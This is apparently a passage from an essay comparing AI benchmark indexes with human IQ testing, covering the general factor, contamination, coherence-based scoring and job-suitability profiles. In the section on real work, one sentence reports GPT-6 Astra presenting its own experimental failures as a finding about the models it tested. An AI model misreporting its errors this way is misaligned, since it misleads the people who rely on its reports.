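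More recent evidence suggests that the general factor is weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for 92% of the variance. Its share fell to 80% in the next six months and to 64% after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that companies had stopped developing models in the same way and begun to specialize.

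The 64% comes from only four models, though, which is too few to show anything. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component will be large whatever the tests measure. Even if the four tests had nothing in common, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer also cautions that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

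A better comparison adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, and uses seven models from each of the two earlier periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. This fits specialization, but the samples are still so small that the correlation between two tests would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.1 for the change to be significant at the 5% level. The average of all ten correlations is somewhat steadier, but they all come from the same few models.

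### How the mix of models changes the result

The correlations also depend on how far apart the models in the sample are. Suppose half the models are old and half are new, and within each generation skill on one test says nothing about skill on another. If the new models are *D* standard deviations better on every test, the correlation in the combined sample is:

correlation = *D*² / (*D*² + 4)

| Distance between generations | Correlation in the combined sample | Share of the first component, four tests |
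|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.50 | 63% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.80 | 85% |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.90 | 93% |

A strong general factor could mean only that newer models are better at everything. The study of flat and uneven profiles had the opposite problem, because leaving out children with high and low IQs made the general factor look weaker.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each of the four benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 93% to 81%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. So models that score well for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others. Kearns removed the effect of model size on another leaderboard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found between human abilities.

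Zhu's data are the most relevant to current models because they come from July 2026, long after models that reason at length became common. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance, so the general factor was still present. In a similar analysis of 156 models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

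| Sample | Models | Tests | Share of variance, first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all models | 22 | 4 | 93% |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 22 | 4 | 81% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Even with a single leaderboard, the result depends on how one counts models. In Zhu's factor analysis, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three factors explain together. When Zhu kept only one entry for each model, that share rose to 90.2%. Adjusting for release date instead lowered it from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

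Krakauer says the first component usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, so AI indexes meet this condition better than IQ tests do. But the AI figure may be high because many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, according to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Ten tests of mathematics and coding would produce a strong general factor without measuring long-term memory at all.

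### Contamination, prompts and tools

A Wechsler examiner reads everyone the same instructions, allows the same help and keeps the questions secret. This makes it reasonable to treat the remaining error as random. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI testers make the same assumption without the same justification. In the simplest theory of human testing, an observed score is the true score plus an error that averages out to zero. For an AI system, they would write something like:

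score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

The middle three terms can shift a score in the same direction every time. If a benchmark's wording lowers one model's score by 5 points, the average of a hundred runs will still be 5 points too low. Averaging repeated IQ tests likewise doesn't remove the error caused by outdated norms.

The most familiar problem is contamination: a model may have seen the test questions during training, or its developer may have trained it on similar ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training on similar questions to teaching a high school student to the SAT. If contamination affects some benchmarks more than others, it creates scatter unrelated to the model's abilities. A check like the person-fit statistic for the WAIS-IV might catch some cases, since a contaminated score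 should stand out from other scores for the same ability.

Contamination may have only a modest effect on model rankings but a much larger one on estimates of how fast AI is improving. Zhu cites a separate analysis that removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination from a combined index. The new ranking correlated at 0.998 with the old one, but the index itself moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

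It is harder to decide whether an AI system should be tested with its tools. An examiner wouldn't let a person write down the numbers in Digit Span, but Krakauer argues that testing a modern AI system without its tools is like testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage depends on a similar decision, because a system that saves notes between conversations could recall yesterday's grocery list without any change to the underlying model. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system could solve with a compensating strategy. That makes sense for comparing an AI with human cognition, but a customer may only care whether the assistant remembers the list.

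According to MindStudio, an AI software vendor, GPT-6 Astra earned its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart had no such adapter. If the product normally works this way, the score fairly describes what it can do. But the chart doesn't separate the improvement in the model from the improvement in its test conditions.

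Testers can reasonably run all models with the same software or choose software to suit each one. Artificial Analysis uses the same software for all, which makes the comparison fair but may hold some models back. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety tests models on freelance work and runs each with the strongest available software for its family. This is closer to how people use the models, but the results then describe a model and its software together.

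The comparison with people is weakest for speed. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's response time depends largely on hardware, network delays and how many other users it is serving. The same model could score higher on speed by running on faster chips. For models that can choose how long to reason, Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the amount of computation instead.

The tests also vary in quality. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and classed one as verified and three as flawed. Epoch could not judge the other four because too little information had been provided.

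### From an index to real work

Epoch has compared its index with how well models do Epoch's own work. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on six models that had tried 11 tasks from Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. The researchers graded each result against the criteria they would expect a human employee to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were within about two points of each other on the index, both averaged 65% on the tasks.

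The next versions did not tie when tested in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were again roughly level on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

A 17-point difference can matter a lot, because real work often follows a noncompensatory rule, where doing well on one requirement can't offset failing another. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A well-written report could not make up for that mistake. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65%, it would complete the whole task about 1% of the time, and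 at 82%, about 14%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how an average can understate the difference between two models.

Still, one pair of models can't show that the index is a poor predictor. People with the same IQ also differ. In Slaughter's group with flat profiles, about one pair in five with equal IQs would differ by 17 points or more in academic fluency. The units are different, so the comparison is rough, but one such pair would not be a reason to discard the full-scale IQ. Chance also affects an average over so few tasks. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average difference over 11 tasks has a typical error of 7.5 points, and the 17-point gap is only a little more than twice that.

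The ranking also depends on the kind of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they found it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 would look clearly better than its index score suggests if Epoch's tasks were the only criterion, but not if GDPx were. Neither set of tasks represents work in general. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate.

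Models that do well on benchmarks still fail at most freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human graders compare each result with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best result eight months earlier was 2.5%. A user would have learned little about these success rates from a benchmark average.

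Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why good evidence at each stage may not add up to a good prediction. A buyer may reason that a model scores well on a benchmark, so it reasons well, so a product built on it will do legal research well, so a lawyer who checks the output will save money. One study may support the benchmark result and another may show that lawyers catch most errors in a different product. Both studies can be sound without either supporting the whole argument. In Reynolds's notation, where "Warr" means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use:

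Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that takes step C₁ of the argument and then step C₂. To connect them, a researcher has to show that C₂ starts where C₁ ended, with the same system, kind of case, conditions, outcome and period. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

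An IQ test faces the same difficulty when a school uses it to predict grades. Psychologists measured the last step directly by comparing thousands of children's IQs with their achievement. But with AI, the product people use often differs from the model that was tested, and both change within months. Reynolds also warns that an average can remove details that a later step needs. If two models both get half of a legal test right, but one fails on old cases and the other on recent ones, a firm that handles only recent cases needs the separate results.

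### How much of the human evidence carries over

The main argument for a single AI index is its predictive power. When Zhu predicted four benchmarks that imitate paid work from the rest of the battery, a simple average explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a real but small gain that disappeared with another family of statistical methods. For someone who doesn't yet know what they will use a model for, one number captures most of the information the benchmarks provide.

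*The Catastrophic Paradox* objects that the correlations have entirely different causes in models and in people. It attributes the general factor in models to training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and the way models split text into pieces, and concludes that the factor has nothing in common with human *g*. The paper presents this as a theorem but does not prove it. Its claim about causes is plausible and is a good reason not to call an AI index an IQ. But it doesn't show that the index predicts nothing, because IQ predicts achievement whether or not Thomson was right that human *g* is not a single cause.

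A stronger objection is that the correlations between human abilities are fairly stable, while AI developers can change the correlations between their models' abilities. A company can train a model heavily on coding and leave its vision as it was, or target the benchmarks that customers watch. Human *g* factors from different test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, according to Krakauer, so psychologists can be confident that a new battery will rank people in much the same way. Studies of IQ and achievement in children with uneven profiles rely on that stability. Evidence from last year's models may not hold for a model trained in a new way.

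An index that predicts work performance well across all models may predict it poorly among the few that a buyer is choosing between, because their scores fall in a narrower range. Suppose the index explains 77% of the variance in work performance across a whole leaderboard, and the buyer considers only leading models, whose index scores have a standard deviation a quarter as large. If the relationship and the size of the errors stay the same, the index explains only about 17% of the variance among them. The tie between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is an extreme case, because any difference in their work performance must come from something the index leaves out.

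Clinicians disagreed about whether scatter itself makes the total less predictive, and the AI results above don't address that question. Researchers could test it with the equation from the studies of children, replacing IQ with the index and achievement with work performance. But that equation has four coefficients, and Epoch's comparison has only six models, too few to estimate them reliably. A useful test would need human graders to score real work from dozens of models with different profiles, all released close enough together that the results didn't simply reflect which ones were newer.

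## Scoring rules for AI that penalize or display unevenness

GPT-5's total of 57% on the ten-domain AGI score includes a zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total could mislead, since a system with a total of 90% would still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero in that domain. A tester can respond to an uneven profile by lowering the total, showing the separate scores beside it, or withholding it, as clinicians do under the 23-point rule. Lowering the total makes sense only if a weakness in one domain limits the system's general ability. Showing the profile leaves that judgment to the user, and withholding the total requires evidence that people would be better off without it.

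### Lowering the total

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati replaces it with the generalized mean:

M_p = (average of x^p)^(1/p)

Here *x* stands for the domain scores, and *p* sets how much a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals and gives the lowest scores the most weight. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

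| Rule | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average of M_p for *p* from −1 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The middle profile has a geometric mean of 0.52, the fourth root of the product of its four scores (0.0729). Its harmonic mean is 0.30, which is 4 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals (13.33). A flat profile gets the same result under every rule.

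Fourati's coherence score uses a range of values of *p* instead of a single one. It is the area under the curve of M_p from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, divided by the width of that range, as in the last row. Fourati applied the score to the published domain scores of two models. The arithmetic mean Fourati used for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
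|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati considers 24% an upper bound because each domain score is also an average. Using geometric means within the domains as well lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19% and its hearing score from 60% to almost zero.

### What a zero does to the score

One zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) keeps this property in its index, a weighted geometric mean. Fourati instead replaces every zero with 0.000001, which could represent the smallest competence a test can detect. GPT-5 therefore has a geometric mean of 16% despite its zero for memory storage.

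If Fourati had set this floor at 1% instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%. No test with a few dozen memory tasks can distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%, so a third of that score would depend on a difference that such a test can't detect.

Small changes to scores near zero also have large effects. Fourati simulates a model like GPT-5 with a memory storage score of 30%. The average rises by only 3 points, but the coherence score goes from 24% to around 55%. A developer who made that one improvement could claim that general intelligence had more than doubled.

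Fourati also tried the method on 17 ordinary benchmarks, where no model scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a coherence score of 67%. On the same published results, GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower coherence score (37% to 40%). GPT-5.1's main weakness was understanding computer screens, where it scored 3.5% to Claude's 36.2%, a gap that matters to users who need that skill. But the measure gives the most weight to the lowest scores, which tests measure least well. If GPT-5.1 had scored 1.6% instead of 1.0% on a very hard mathematics contest, its coherence score would have risen by about 1.5 points and its average by only 0.04.

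It can also rank systems in an odd order. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets about 38%, slightly less than a system that scores 40% in all ten. Yet the first system would be the better choice for almost any job that doesn't need the missing ability.

### Does a high IQ require balanced abilities?

Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning high competence in every essential ability, and that human intelligence scores reflect this. The full-scale IQ does not reflect this requirement because it is a sum, so persons A and B both get 106. Fourati cites the positive correlations between human abilities, but the full-scale IQ doesn't subtract anything when a person's abilities are uneven.

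Watkins and colleagues did not find that children with uneven profiles do worse in reading or mathematics than their IQ predicts. Fourati is right that working memory and speed can limit reasoning, but the total score already includes both abilities, so an extra penalty for unevenness needs separate evidence.

The human evidence may not apply to a true zero, though. A child with a processing speed of 66 can still copy symbols, only slowly, while GPT-5 could not do the memory storage tasks at all. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers work around this by putting whole documents or programs into a model's working memory. This is expensive and fails for tasks that accumulate context over days or weeks. So a strength can offset this weakness in a short task but not in a long one, and no single value of *p* is right for both.

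Fourati supports these scores by comparing them with results on other benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to the 10% to 18% it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages depend on how hard a test's makers chose to make it. Scores on an easier reasoning benchmark could have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

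The size of the penalty also depends on the scale. Person B's four index scores have an arithmetic mean of 105 and a harmonic mean of 102. Converting the same scores to percentiles changes these means to 56 and 30. B looks almost balanced in IQ points because an IQ of zero is far outside the range of human scores. A tester who wants to penalize unevenness therefore first has to justify where the scale puts zero.

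### Matching a profile to a job

A published profile needs no single penalty that suits every use, but the user has to know which abilities a job requires. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems and jobs in terms of the same abilities. They started with 18 abilities from psychology and had two language models rate every question in a large set of benchmarks from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability it requires. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged others that the same questions tended to require. This left eight abilities and 19,535 questions.

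For each ability a question requires, the margin is the system's estimated level minus the required level. Prunty and colleagues combine the margins with a soft minimum:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The combined margin is a soft minimum, which is close to the average margin when τ is near 0 and close to the lowest margin when τ is very large. Suppose a system exceeds the requirement by 2 on three abilities and falls short by 2 on a fourth. The average margin is 1 and the lowest is −2. With τ at 1, the value the researchers chose, the soft minimum is −0.67. If the model's constant term is zero, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 73% using the average, 34% using the soft minimum and 12% using the lowest margin.

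They chose τ = 1 because it recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems well. But they generated the simulated answers with the same rule, so the result doesn't show that real tasks follow it. They leave that question to later work.

The table shows the average estimates for six systems from Google and OpenAI, none of them among today's leaders.

| Ability | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 |
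| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of view) | 0.29 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best scored 2.37. The gaps between abilities are harder to interpret, because the researchers don't assume that level 4 of one ability is as demanding as level 4 of another. Without a human norm sample, it isn't clear how much worse these systems are at object permanence than at language.

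To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of the exponentials of its ability estimates in the table, which is equivalent to an ordinary weighted average of the estimates. A geometric mean of the estimates themselves would penalize unevenness, but under this formula a strength can fully offset a weakness in the final score. The soft minimum does limit such offsetting when the abilities are estimated.

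Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, so a company that only wanted to choose a system could have used a total score. The profiles were more useful for choosing tasks. At one company with 35 respondents, communication and research were important and suited current AI, while problem solving was important but suited it less well.

Nobody has yet tested whether these suitability scores predict success at work. In simulations, the method put two systems in the right order about 90% of the time, but the data were again generated from the method's own assumptions. Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative, not as probabilities of success. Their survey measured how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task requires. Taking a phone message and negotiating a contract both depend on language, but a system could be good enough for the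 first and not the second. For now, the scores can help a company decide what to try first, but the company would still need to run a trial.

### Profiles without a total

Some organizations publish only a profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing ten faculties and reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would supply the human norms that current AI indexes lack. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems, and the researchers say the link between each faculty and real work still needs evidence.

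The OECD rates AI on nine scales with five levels each. The ratings describe the state of the art across all systems, so there may be no single system that reaches every level shown. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could mark human-level general intelligence. This is a strict minimum rule, because a lower level on any one scale would rule it out. A follow-up paper, OECD (2026), applied the scales to occupations and found that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. A total across the nine scales would hide that difference.

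### What a rule for withholding the total would need

A rule for withholding an AI system's total score when its subscores are too uneven would need a cutoff with a known base rate, a stated purpose for the total, and evidence that the total misleads people about systems beyond the cutoff. The 23-point rule for IQ had none of these when clinicians adopted it.

The base rate of large gaps depends heavily on the tests. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on one leaderboard. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on 22 kinds of ability, mostly in Chinese, and found an average of 0.26. Their tests separate professional fields such as law and medicine from general reasoning, and their sample includes models built for special purposes. To flag the 10% of models with the largest gaps on a ten-domain battery, a tester using the IQ scale, with other models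 as the norm, would need a cutoff of about 28 points if the domains correlate at 0.79 and about 53 points if they correlate at 0.26, so a cutoff from one battery would be useless on the other.

Evaluators have to decide what a total is for before they set a cutoff for withholding it, because a total can be good for one use and bad for another. Suppose the total is meant to predict success at office work, and correlates with it at 0.8 for models with small gaps between their scores and at 0.6 for models with large ones. A study would need about 100 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Different versions of the same model would add less information than the same number of unrelated models. Epoch's six models are far too few, so nobody can justify a general rule for withholding AI totals yet.

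A tester can warn against a particular use without such a study. If a job requires the system to remember a client from month to month, a zero for memory storage rules it out, regardless of its total or the gap between its scores. Before looking at the scores, the tester can set a minimum for each ability the job requires. Under Social Security's mixed rule, one low part score can also decide the outcome, but only when the total is close to the cutoff.

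### A sample report line

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile with the total. A short version could fit on one line of a leaderboard:

GPT-5 (2025) scored 57% in total, with domain scores ranging from 0% for long-term memory storage to 100%. The total is a general summary. The intended use is editing a document in one session, which doesn't require memory between sessions.

For another use, the scores stay the same but the advice changes:

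GPT-5 (2025) scored 57% in total, and its domain scores ranged from 0% in long-term memory storage to 100%. The total should not be used to judge whether it is suitable for assisting the same client for six months, because this use requires memory between sessions.

The range shows how uneven the scores are, and the lowest domain shows where the system is weakest. The line also needs an intended use, because whether the weakness matters depends on what the system will be used for. The full report should also give the weights, the margin of error, the date and any tools the system had. The advice in the second line might need to change if the system had a tool that saves notes between sessions.

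If a buyer knows how often each kind of task will come up, the report can add a total weighted by those frequencies, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes. A model that scores 90% on coding and 60% on law averages 75%, but a firm whose work is nine-tenths law and one-tenth coding should expect about 63%. If nobody knows the mix of tasks, the same paper suggests reporting the standard deviation of the error rates divided by their mean. In this example, the error rates are 10% and 40%, so the ratio is 15% divided by 25%, or 0.6. Error rates of 1% and 4% would give the same ratio, so it can't replace the scores.

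### Rankings, progress and the choice of domains

Buyers can't read ten scores for each of several hundred models, and if testers withheld the total, many people would calculate their own. Researchers also need one number for some large comparisons, where a rough total is more useful than a set of profiles. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, used Epoch's index to compare the models in thousands of papers with the best ones available. Two of its main results went in the same direction under two other rankings, while a third held under only one.

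A single ranking can still be a poor guide to choosing among the best models. Fang and colleagues ranked 304 models with three sets of weights, which favored general ability, professional knowledge or reasoning. The average model's rank moved by 11.4 places, less than 4% of the list, so a single ranking can still separate strong models from weak ones. But Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth when the weights changed, and Fang and colleagues conclude that a single ranking is not enough for choosing a model. A leaderboard could let users sort by intended use as well as by total score. Epoch already publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, as Lee shows.

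Withholding totals would also hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so under a rule that withheld totals for that reason, neither would have received one, although GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's. A strict geometric mean, with no floor, would have given both models a total of zero.

The objection that domain lists are arbitrary is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in the total. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, and their ten faculties include social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Prunty and colleagues adapted their work activities from a US government database of occupations. Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields from that database, because AI affects some parts of the economy far more than others. Each list suits a different purpose, and Hendrycks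 and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

How tasks are grouped into domains can distort any total, but it can distort totals that penalize weakness much more. Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory storage and memory retrieval as separate domains, on which GPT-5 scored 0% and 40%. If they had combined the two into one domain with a score of 20%, GPT-5's average would have risen from 57% to 61% and its coherence score from 24% to around 55%, with no change in its abilities. Testers should therefore publish the results of individual tasks, so that users can regroup them and see whether a model's apparent weakness depends on the grouping.
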